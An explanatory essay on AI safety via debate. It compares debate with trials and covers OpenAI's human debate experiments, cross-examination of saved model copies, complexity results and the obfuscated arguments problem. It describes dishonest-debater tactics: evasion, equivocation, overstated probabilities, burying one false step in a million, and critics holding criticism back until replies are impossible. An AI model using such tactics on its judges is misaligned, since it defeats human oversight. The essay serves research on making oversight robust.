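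Partisanship does more harm when advisers can conceal what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to find information, but the less of it the adviser reveals.

Cross-examination, which lawyers usually offer as the cure for concealment, makes decisions worse overall in the model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026). The model's fact-finder is fully rational and knows that each side may have held something back. A cross-examiner tries to show that the other side did so, but sometimes makes an honest witness look dishonest. For any given evidence, cross-examination doesn't change the chance of a wrong decision, but it shifts some of the errors in the cross-examiner's favour.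 Decisions get worse because it also makes honest evidence less valuable, so the parties gather less of it. Letting the witness's own side ask further questions corrects much of the damage, since it restores the credibility of honest witnesses more often than that of dishonest ones. A debate in which the accused debater always gets a reply has a similar safeguard.

Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on how cross-examination works. There is also little evidence for or against much of the theory of advocacy, which makes the available measurements more important.

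### How often do trial judges and juries agree?

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported what 555 American trial judges would have decided in 3,576 criminal jury trials from the 1950s. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked trial judges to record their own verdict before the jury returned, and also questioned jurors and lawyers.

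| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge convicts | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

These figures split hung juries equally between convictions and acquittals. The totals are very similar for studies almost fifty years apart, but agreement in the later study ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

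Most disagreements went in the defendant's favour. Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries required stronger proof, and that jurors in close cases felt free to act on values outside the law. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) calls this the jury's "liberation" from the law. Eisenberg and colleagues found support for the idea that juries require stronger proof. When trial judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time.

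Kalven and Zeisel concluded that disagreements between judges and juries did not come from jurors misunderstanding the evidence, and Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence or complex law explained them. These findings are somewhat reassuring about weak fact-finders, but mostly for ordinary criminal cases, since a dispute about a machine-learning system's code would be much harder for a jury than most burglary trials.

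The comparison has other weaknesses. The trial judges answered a hypothetical question, while the jury's verdict had real consequences. Prosecutors avoid taking weak cases to trial, and many defendants accept a plea deal first, so the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of disputes.

### Why is agreement not accuracy?

Trial judges and juries would often agree even if they decided each case independently, because both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated from their conviction rates that they would agree 62% of the time by chance. Excluding trials without a verdict, he found that they actually agreed in 80% of Kalven and Zeisel's cases and 77% of the later cases.

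Agreement also includes cases in which both are wrong. If trial judges and juries are equally accurate, each being right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 77%, p has to be about 87% or 13%, since two fact-finders who are usually wrong would agree as often as two who are usually right. Only outside knowledge can rule out the lower value. Spencer chose the higher one, which gave an accuracy of 87% for the later cases and 89% for the earlier ones.

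He argued that these estimates are probably too high. A convincing liar may fool both the trial judge and the jury, so that they agree on the wrong verdict. If trial judges are more accurate than juries, the jury's share of the errors also grows. With trial judges ten percentage points more accurate, for example, the estimates for juries fall to 82% and 84%.

Spencer then used ratings of the strength of the evidence to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. In one of his two preferred models, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. In the other, they convicted 20% of those who were truly not guilty. Wrongful acquittals were still more common than wrongful convictions, because the models implied that nearly three-quarters of defendants were guilty. Out of every 100 defendants, the first model implies about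 7 wrongful convictions and 10 wrongful acquittals, which means that about one in ten convicted defendants was not guilty.

These numbers are uncertain because they come from 290 trials in four places that researchers did not choose to be representative, and the 25% estimate has a standard error of seven percentage points. The model also ignores strong but misleading evidence, which would lead a judge and jury to make the same mistake. The meaning of "not guilty" is unclear too, because acquitting a defendant who committed the crime is legally correct if the prosecution cannot prove it, even though the verdict is factually wrong.

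Better data are hard to get because the truth rarely emerges after a trial. DNA tests have shown that juries made mistakes even in death-penalty cases, but few cases have such evidence, and those that do are not typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in courts and concentrates on predictions of events such as rearrest, partly because it is hard to measure whether a decision is legally correct.

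Debate experiments that use questions with known answers are better evidence about accuracy than how often trial judges and juries agree. Trials add experience with real stakes and with advocates who have spent years learning how to persuade.

### Do opposing experts help jurors spot weak science?

Scientific testimony is the part of a trial most like AI debate, because the witnesses know far more than the fact-finder. Psychologists study it with mock jurors, who read or hear an invented trial and give a verdict. If some jurors receive sound research and others flawed research, a difference between the two groups' verdicts shows that jurors noticed the flaw.

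Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes mock jurors who recognised a missing control group but not subtler problems with a study's design. Without instruction, people also failed to see that small samples are more likely to mislead than large ones.

They also struggle with fallacious reasoning. Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave undergraduates two bad arguments about a characteristic that linked a suspect to a crime. If 2% of people share the characteristic, a prosecutor might say that the suspect is 98% certain to be guilty, which ignores how many innocent people would also match. A defence lawyer might say that thousands of people in the city match, so the evidence is worthless, although it has ruled out everyone else. Most students missed the error in at least one argument and reached conclusions consistent with it.

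American trial judges are supposed to exclude unreliable science. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the quality of the research made no difference to whether trial judges would admit an expert's testimony. This leaves the opposing side to expose flaws in the research, as in debate.

Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, summarises a series of studies on whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flawed science. In one experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed methods. Some jurors read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either gave a standard rebuttal or addressed the first expert's methods directly. The replies made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. If they had taught jurors to recognise bad science, they should have damaged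 the flawed testimony more than the sound testimony. Jurors also returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution's expert testified, regardless of whether the defence's science was valid or the reply addressed its methods.

Another mock trial, with 155 participants and invalid testimony about a hair comparison, seems to point the other way. An opposing expert led to more verdicts of not guilty, while instructions from the trial judge had no effect. An opposing expert would be a useful safeguard when the original testimony is bad. But since the original testimony was always invalid, general distrust of experts would have produced the same verdicts as understanding the flaw. An experiment has to include sound testimony as well to tell these apart.

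Cross-examination has a mixed record. Kovera reports that it does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in research. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony. Critics objected that the questioning was harsher than a court would allow and that the participants never deliberated. Mock trials of other kinds have not shown the same reversal.

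Even jurors who recognise good evidence may not act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. So asking debate judges to rate the arguments does not show how well they will choose between the answers.

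Most of these studies use written summaries and short sessions, while real jurors can discuss the evidence for days, so the studies may understate what a jury can do. Among legal studies, they still come closest to testing whether a non-expert can learn from one expert that another is wrong, which is the question debate depends on.

### What do courts want besides the truth?

A court can deliberately accept more wrong verdicts to avoid the worse kind. In American criminal trials, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because courts consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy is to convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty, a jury should therefore acquit them all, even though about 80 of those verdicts will be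 factually wrong. Convicting them all would produce only about 20 errors, but each would be ten times as bad.

It is unclear how well jurors follow such rules. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express standards of proof as probabilities. The judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 89% certainty and the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" at 61%. The jurors put them at 79% and 77%. Real juries are more lenient than trial judges in criminal cases, although these answers suggest they would be harsher.

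Courts also value finality, so statutes of limitations bar even strong claims once they are too old. Other rules keep out evidence to protect relationships. For example, a lawyer usually cannot be forced to reveal what a client said in confidence, even if it would settle the case.

These goals limit what we can infer from trials. Juries' leniency doesn't give us reason to expect a debate judge to favour one side, because the rules of debate treat both debaters alike. A debate used in training can run again with a different judge or more time, while a court has to protect its verdicts from endless challenge. And if a trial misses the truth because a rule kept out relevant evidence, we learn little from that failure about whether opposing arguments help a fact-finder.

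### What should go wrong in debate?

After setting these differences aside, someone who takes the trial comparison seriously should expect five kinds of failure.

The most familiar is *rhetoric*. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of bias among jurors, lists an expert's appearance, pay and manner of presentation among the factors that affect how jurors receive testimony. Debaters that write text have no physical appearance, but they can still sound confident, fluent or experienced. Style should matter least when the judge can check the disputed point directly. It should also matter less when both debaters write equally well, unless the false answer is easier to defend eloquently.

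*Prior belief* should cause errors in some debates and not others. The coin game suggests that a judge who starts with the wrong opinion can recover if both debaters have an incentive to present evidence and the judge weighs it properly. A judge who consistently gives one kind of evidence too much weight will not recover, even in a longer debate. Experiments could test this by varying the two kinds of bias separately.

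Mock-jury studies also suggest that trials have *order effects*, but not in a consistent direction. In some studies, expert testimony influenced jurors only when it came after the other evidence, and in others only when it came before. The trial comparison therefore predicts that changing the order of the debaters may change the verdict, but not which debater will benefit. Running the same debate in both orders would show whether the order affects the verdict.

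The trial and proof comparisons differ most on *incomprehension*. Under the proof comparison, an honest debater can narrow a technical dispute to one step that the judge can check. The experiments with opposing experts suggest that the judge may instead distrust both debaters and fall back on a prior opinion. This should happen mainly when the judge could not recognise the flaw even after someone pointed it out. If the flaw is as simple as a missing control group, a good reply may be enough. A fair test would include debates in which the expert under attack is right, because a judge who has merely become more suspicious will do well only when that expert is wrong.

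Finally, *unequal advocates* should produce wrong verdicts, as happens in the coin game when one side can gather evidence more easily. Kalven and Zeisel found that differences between lawyers explained few of the disagreements between trial judges and juries, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, since a better lawyer may persuade both judge and jury. If the debaters can't be matched but the judge knows which one is better informed, economic theory suggests giving that debater the burden of proof. If the better-informed debater doesn't produce the evidence, the judge has more reason to think it doesn't exist.

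## Do courtroom devices such as cross-examination work in AI debate?

Courts have long experience with witnesses who dodge questions and advocates who mislead juries. If debate fails in the same ways as trials, some of the courts' remedies may work for it too. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tested several of these remedies on human debaters, changing the rules whenever the side arguing for the wrong answer found a way to win.

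### Physics puzzles before a lay judge

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the first six months of this work. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of someone who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful thought but little mathematics. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and then turns into that weight of water.)

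At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from an online marketplace judged the debates, many of them in a rush. The team then recruited bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team decided to keep revising the rules until judges could find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

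This research was informal, and Beth Barnes, who led much of it, told Filan, the host of an AI safety podcast, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it. The rules kept changing, one researcher sometimes played both sides, and the team did not report how often judges were right under each set of rules. The work is therefore better evidence about failures than about remedies. A single dishonest win shows that a trick exists, but honest debaters may keep winning under a new rule only because nobody has thought of the right trick yet.

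### How did the dishonest side win?

Some dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and then asked its own question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

Other dishonest debaters misled the judge by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually correct but pointed to the wrong answer. If they did this persuasively, the honest debater ended up attacking the dishonest account instead of presenting a better one.

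The hardest problem to fix was ambiguity. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The honest side could explain the trick, but an explanation of a few hundred characters often failed to convince the judge.

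A trial lawyer would recognise all this, but Barnes did not think a more attentive judge would solve the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a lay judge cannot tell which accusation to pursue, however closely she listens. The debaters know which one to pursue, and most of the team's remedies try to use that knowledge, much as the halving argument does in the proof comparison.

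### Forcing the dispute to narrow

To stop evasion, the team replaced free text with fixed claims and objections. In each round, both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims at the same time. They then object to parts of each other's arguments, and concede or challenge each objection they receive. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The last round should concern a very narrow question. The judge decides who won it, and that debater wins the whole debate. In its own games, the team made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

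These rules gave debaters a new way to mislead with true statements, because the honest debater had to pick a claim to attack and every claim might be correct. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the solution. Every round includes the extra question of whether the claims, taken together, favour one answer over the other, and the honest debater can choose to argue about that instead.

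Probabilities also needed new rules. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed a *proper scoring rule*, which awards points so that a debater does best on average by stating its real probability. One such rule uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 claims like this one, the dishonest debater scores about 2 points more than the honest one on the 98 true claims but about 10.6 points less on the two false ones.

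Claims can also depend on each other. An honest debater may know that A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance of being true, it seems to accept a 25% chance that both are. The revised rules let it say that A has a 50% chance and that B has no chance if A is true.

Someone also has to choose the topic of the next round. If the debaters choose at random intervals, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. So a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose. If neither is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times because it will win in the end. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error. This works only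 when the honest debater can locate the error, and the team found that long arguments could hide errors from both sides.

### Why question a saved copy?

Narrow rounds made ambiguity worse, since a claim of a few words had to be understood without its context. A debater can ask its opponent what a claim meant, but by then the opponent knows which part of its argument is under attack and can pick the most convenient meaning.

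Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Chelsea Voss suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. This is easy with an AI system because the developers can save a copy of the debater immediately after it makes a statement, and its opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of what has happened since, so it cannot tailor its answer to later developments.

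Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, both counts are correct, but they count 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in it. The honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater whether the range includes 5, then attacks the sum or the second count, depending on the answer. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. If the copy refuses to commit, the honest debater can quote that too if the dishonest debater later relies on the claim.

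All of this happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. But the honest debater must predict what the copy will say in order to choose the right line of attack. Barnes and colleagues assumed that it could, because both debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that identical debaters might each concentrate on their own side of the case and know little about the other's. A reply suggested letting both roles draw on the same internal computation, but it was uncertain how well this would work.

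De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, argue that cross-examination in court mainly aims to defeat a witness's testimony with *higher-order evidence*, which bears on the testimony's reliability and not directly on the facts of the case. An AI debater can discredit its opponent this way too, but it mainly uses the saved copy of its opponent to establish what a claim means and then attack the claim itself. Lawyers have a weaker version of this device. They can confront a witness with a statement made before the trial, but they cannot go back and ask that earlier witness a new question.

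As in court, cross-examination can make an honest debater look dishonest. Under the 2019 rules, a debater may ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten is about 40%. A judge who sees only that answer, and not the good ones, may draw the wrong conclusion.

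### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate solve problems beyond PSPACE. The halving argument works only if the judge can read the full state of the computation at each midpoint. If the state is too big to read, Alice can only describe it loosely and can later reinterpret her description, as the iceberg debater did.

*NEXP*, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions can be exponentially long, whereas solutions to NP problems have to be reasonably short. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be larger.

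A short rule can describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries. Alice might claim that three colours are enough to colour such a map so that no two neighbours match, though she could never write out the whole colouring. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask her for the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, but she can avoid a match by making up her answers as she goes.

With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a fresh copy of Alice, saved just after she made her claim, so no copy knows what he asked the others. If the copies always give the same colour for the same country, Alice has in effect committed herself to a colour for all 2¹⁰⁰ countries. If her claim is false, two neighbours must have the same colour, and Bob only has to show the judge that pair. If the copies vary their answers, he can keep asking about one country until he gets two different colours.

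Cross-examination resembles the police practice of questioning suspects in separate rooms, and complexity theorists studied a mathematical version long before AI debate. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier who questions two provers separately can settle any problem in NEXP, even if the provers agreed on a story beforehand. Their proof fails when the problem includes an oracle, the black box that stands for human judgement. The version with opposing debaters still works in that case, so cross-examination is useful for the kind of question that debate is meant to answer.

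Cross-examination prevents Alice from changing her story, but it doesn't help Bob find a bad pair among 2¹⁰⁰ countries. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) credit cross-examination with extending debate to NEXP, but point out that the result, like the 2018 theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

"Cross-examination" has two meanings in this field. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it for the device described here, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the current context and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true. In their 2026 work on how much a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for a procedure in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a mistake. That version needs no saved copy of the opponent,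 but the computation has to be short enough to write down.

### How far have researchers tested these devices?

The human debaters had to approximate cross-examination because nobody can save a copy of a person. In one version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return to the ambiguous statement and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could have gone back repeatedly. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They discussed several examples but gave no figures.

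They also proposed a version for teams of two, in which each debater's partner leaves the room. If Alice suspects Bob of changing his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and Alice's team wins if he or she correctly guesses which one came from Bob's partner. The researchers had not tried this when they published it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should make an accusation, even an unjustified one.

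AI debaters would avoid these difficulties but might have others. A dishonest debater does best if its answers are consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners lose unless they make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. They thought that such a game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle down.

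More recently, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the right of reply on problems in mathematics, code and logic. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. With the more capable models, further exchanges between proposer and critic made no measurable difference. When Gemini 3.1 Pro debated logic puzzles before Gemini 3 Flash, the judge scored 0.906 with replies and 0.896 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither had been trained to win debates. Replies may matter more against an opponent that has learned to mislead.

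### Should some arguments be inadmissible?

Courts also protect juries by keeping some evidence from them. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, American courts admit relevant evidence unless a rule or law excludes it. Rule 403 allows the trial judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues, causing unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The rule exists mainly because juries are fallible. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need most of it, because they would give misleading evidence the weight it deserved.

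One proposal would do the same in AI debate by training debaters not to use kinds of argument that tend to mislead people, or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. Barnes made similar suggestions to Filan. Debaters could argue about whether a statement used a dubious persuasive technique, separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious, and the rules could ban political arguments or harmful kinds of rhetoric.

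A sceptic questioned whether rules of evidence have evolved towards truth. The rules may instead have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. Defenders can answer that finding the truth is an official purpose of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and that most exclusions make sense as corrections for human error. Courts also interpret exceptions such as marital confidentiality narrowly because these exceptions get in the way of finding the truth.

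Knowing what the rules of evidence are for doesn't show that they work. Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was correct, so they have had few chances to find out which exclusions help. AI developers can test a rule by running thousands of debates on questions with known answers, with and without it. Until someone does this, the rules are best treated as hypotheses about what misleads people.

A mediator also needs to recognise a misleading argument. A broad standard like Rule 403 requires the mediator to weigh the argument's value against its dangers, which may be as hard as judging the debate. A ban on specific techniques is easier to enforce, but debaters in training will look for persuasive tricks it doesn't cover. If the mediator is another AI model, they may also learn to exploit its errors.

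### Lessons from debating contests

Competitive debate has its own rules against unfair persuasion. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former high-school debater, recommends borrowing from American policy debate. In that format, two teams of two give opening speeches called constructives, each followed by cross-examination, and then shorter rebuttals that may not introduce new arguments. The affirmative team speaks first and last to compensate for having the burden of proof.

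The post responded to training runs in which AI critics saved their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Banning new arguments in rebuttals addresses this directly. Reversing the order of the speeches also gives the last word to the side with the burden of proof.

Two former debaters who now work on AI debate were sceptical. David Africa thought contests revealed more about how debate fails than about what it can achieve. Debaters learn to speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. He also warned that extra roles and rules could weaken the benefits of self-play, in which a model learns by debating itself. Ethan Elasky observed that the most competitive American formats had lost nearly all their rules except speaking times and sides, and that teams often did not debate the announced topic.

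Elasky's other objection comes from complexity theory. If each side has to present its full case at the start, the case can be no longer than the debater has time to write. This limits debate to the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins. The 2018 proposal was meant to go further by exploring one path through an argument too large to write out. Elasky suggested less drastic ways to stop late surprises, such as letting a debater pay for another round, or accepting a new argument only if it responds to something new. Barnes, who had made the same point about MA in 2020, still thought written cases were close to how people would run debates in practice.

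So far, people with relevant experience disagree on this, and the post reports no tests of the policy format with AI. Policy debaters can reach about 300 words per minute because speeches have time limits and judges reward more arguments. Limiting the length of AI debates could similarly produce compressed language that people find hard to follow.

### Who should win if the judge can't decide?

Interactive proofs have no burden of proof, because the verifier is never undecided. Debate protocols, however, often have a default verdict, and two of them put the burden on the critic. Under the 2019 rules, the judge was to assume an argument was correct if nobody could show a flaw in it. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a deployed system trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

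This default makes sense if the critic has unlimited computing power, because it would have found any flaw. A real critic may raise no objection only because the flaw was too hard to find. Reversing the default would lead the judge to reject many correct answers, because they take more time to establish than the judge has.

| If the judge can't decide | Who gains by confusing the judge | Who may lose unfairly |
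|---|---|---|
| The proposer wins | A proposer with a false answer | A critic who knows the answer is wrong but can't show why |
| The critic wins | A critic attacking a correct answer | A proposer whose correct answer takes too long to prove |
| They draw | Whoever expects to lose | Whoever is right |

Which side should win when the judge is undecided depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the judge is undecided in 20 debates, and the proposer is right in 12 of them. Letting the proposer win by default produces eight wrong verdicts, and letting the critic win produces 12. But if accepting a false answer is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, as it might be when an AI agent wants to change a bank's security software, the critic should win by default. In training, the default also gives the side it favours less reason to make the issue clear.

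Judges may have a default even if nobody gives them one. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges strongly tended to agree with a lone adviser. Adding a critic made the judges much less likely to accept wrong answers but no more likely to reject correct ones. However, they then often deferred to the critic instead. With the stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge was right 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 46.6% of the time when the critic was wrong, although harder questions probably explain part of this gap.

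Barnes and colleagues also told their judges to presume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept any claim that both sides agreed on, and decide against a debater as soon as there was compelling evidence of a lie. The researchers knew the presumption might be false, but argued that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, optimal play will be honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge treats two liars. But it may matter early in training, when both debaters are still partly dishonest and the rule may not reliably reward the one that lies less.

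They were less sure what judges should infer from a concession. Under the rules, judges were to treat a conceded objection as probably valid and assume there were no other obvious objections. But a debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance of success, even if it is probably wrong. Its opponent should contest the objection only if that is safer than conceding. Debaters may therefore concede a point for tactical reasons, and the judge will learn less from the concession than the rules imply.

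## Why can an honest debater lose to an error nobody can find?

Most of the rules the OpenAI team tried in 2019 and 2020 rely on the honest debater knowing which of the opponent's steps is wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that the honest debater often doesn't know. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and an equally expert opponent who was sure the conclusion was false still could not find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might be an important limit on what debate can do.

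### What makes an argument obfuscated?

Four conditions have to hold:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A few wrong steps, perhaps only one, are enough to make the argument fail.
3. The argument has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to turn up a wrong one.
4. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This is a problem mainly because the judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from a correct one. A correct argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can make the same objection to it.

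| | Obfuscated argument | Long, correct argument |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | False, and both debaters know it | True, and both debaters know it |
| Wrong steps | A few, in unknown places | None |
| What the critic tells the judge | Some step is wrong, but I can't say which | Some step is wrong, but I can't say which |
| What the judge finds when she checks a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

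Checking steps gives the judge very little evidence. Suppose she thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, and an obfuscated argument would have one wrong step in a million. If she checks 100 steps at random and finds them all correct, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to 50.0025%.

The honest debater loses this way only if they also cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found any error that existed. Someone defending a three-line proof can reasonably say that a capable critic would have spotted any mistake. For a long argument, this may be untrue, or the debater may not know whether it is true. Even a debater who knows it is true, from experience with many similar arguments, may be unable to show this to the judge.

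### A number with unknown factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate about whether it has any prime factors. Bob, who is honest, says that it does, and he can know this without finding one. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so we know 91 isn't prime without having found its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run similar tests on numbers with hundreds of digits.

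Alice says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly simplified version of the example, she therefore picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor from X up to the square root.

Exactly one of these is false. For 91, with X = 5, the factor 7 is in the upper range. For RSA-2048, Alice picks X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side, and Bob can't tell which claim to attack. If he could always tell, he could find the factor in about 1,000 rounds by repeatedly halving the range. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post, describes a version in which Alice cuts the range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob then has to check every interval,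 so debating saves him no work.

Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's argument. His case consists of a lemma and a proof that his test never wrongly calls a prime number composite if the lemma is true. She says she knows that one of these steps is wrong, but not which. No matter how much detail the debaters add, the judge keeps seeing one debater who is certain of a step and another who gives it a small chance of being wrong.

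The example depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number from the same series of challenges. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used a known algorithm and the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics processor. Difficulty rises so steeply with size that this does not put a 2,048-bit number within reach. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor an 896-bit number the same month, and that later rumours of an AI lab breaking RSA-2048 did not prove true. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not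 name the algorithms. A fast public method of factoring would let Bob find Alice's false claim, so the problem would need a different example.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the example to defeat debate in practice. Bob could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so a critic who can't find a mistake has a weak case. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof, and in this example she probably could.

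### Hiding one false step among a million

The trick can also be built from formal logic, without factoring. The statement "P ⇒ Q" means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Alice has to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong, and if A is true, her second claim is wrong because F is false. So exactly one of her claims is wrong, and she doesn't know which.

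She then splits each claim again. To defend A, she picks another statement B that is 50% likely to be true, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, she does the same with a statement C. She now has four claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one:

| If | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
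| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

When Alice splits a true claim this way, both parts are true. When she splits a false one, exactly one part is false, so repeatedly splitting a false claim always leaves one false step. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has 1,048,576 steps, and a judge who checks 100 of them at random will find the false one about once in 10,000 tries.

Bob can do better than guessing if he has some sense of where the error is, but that sense has to be very accurate. If he guesses at each of 20 splits in the argument, he reaches the false step about once in a million debates. If he picks the right half 60% of the time, his chance is still only about 1 in 27,000. His chance rises to 12% if he picks correctly 90% of the time, and to 82% if he picks correctly 99% of the time.

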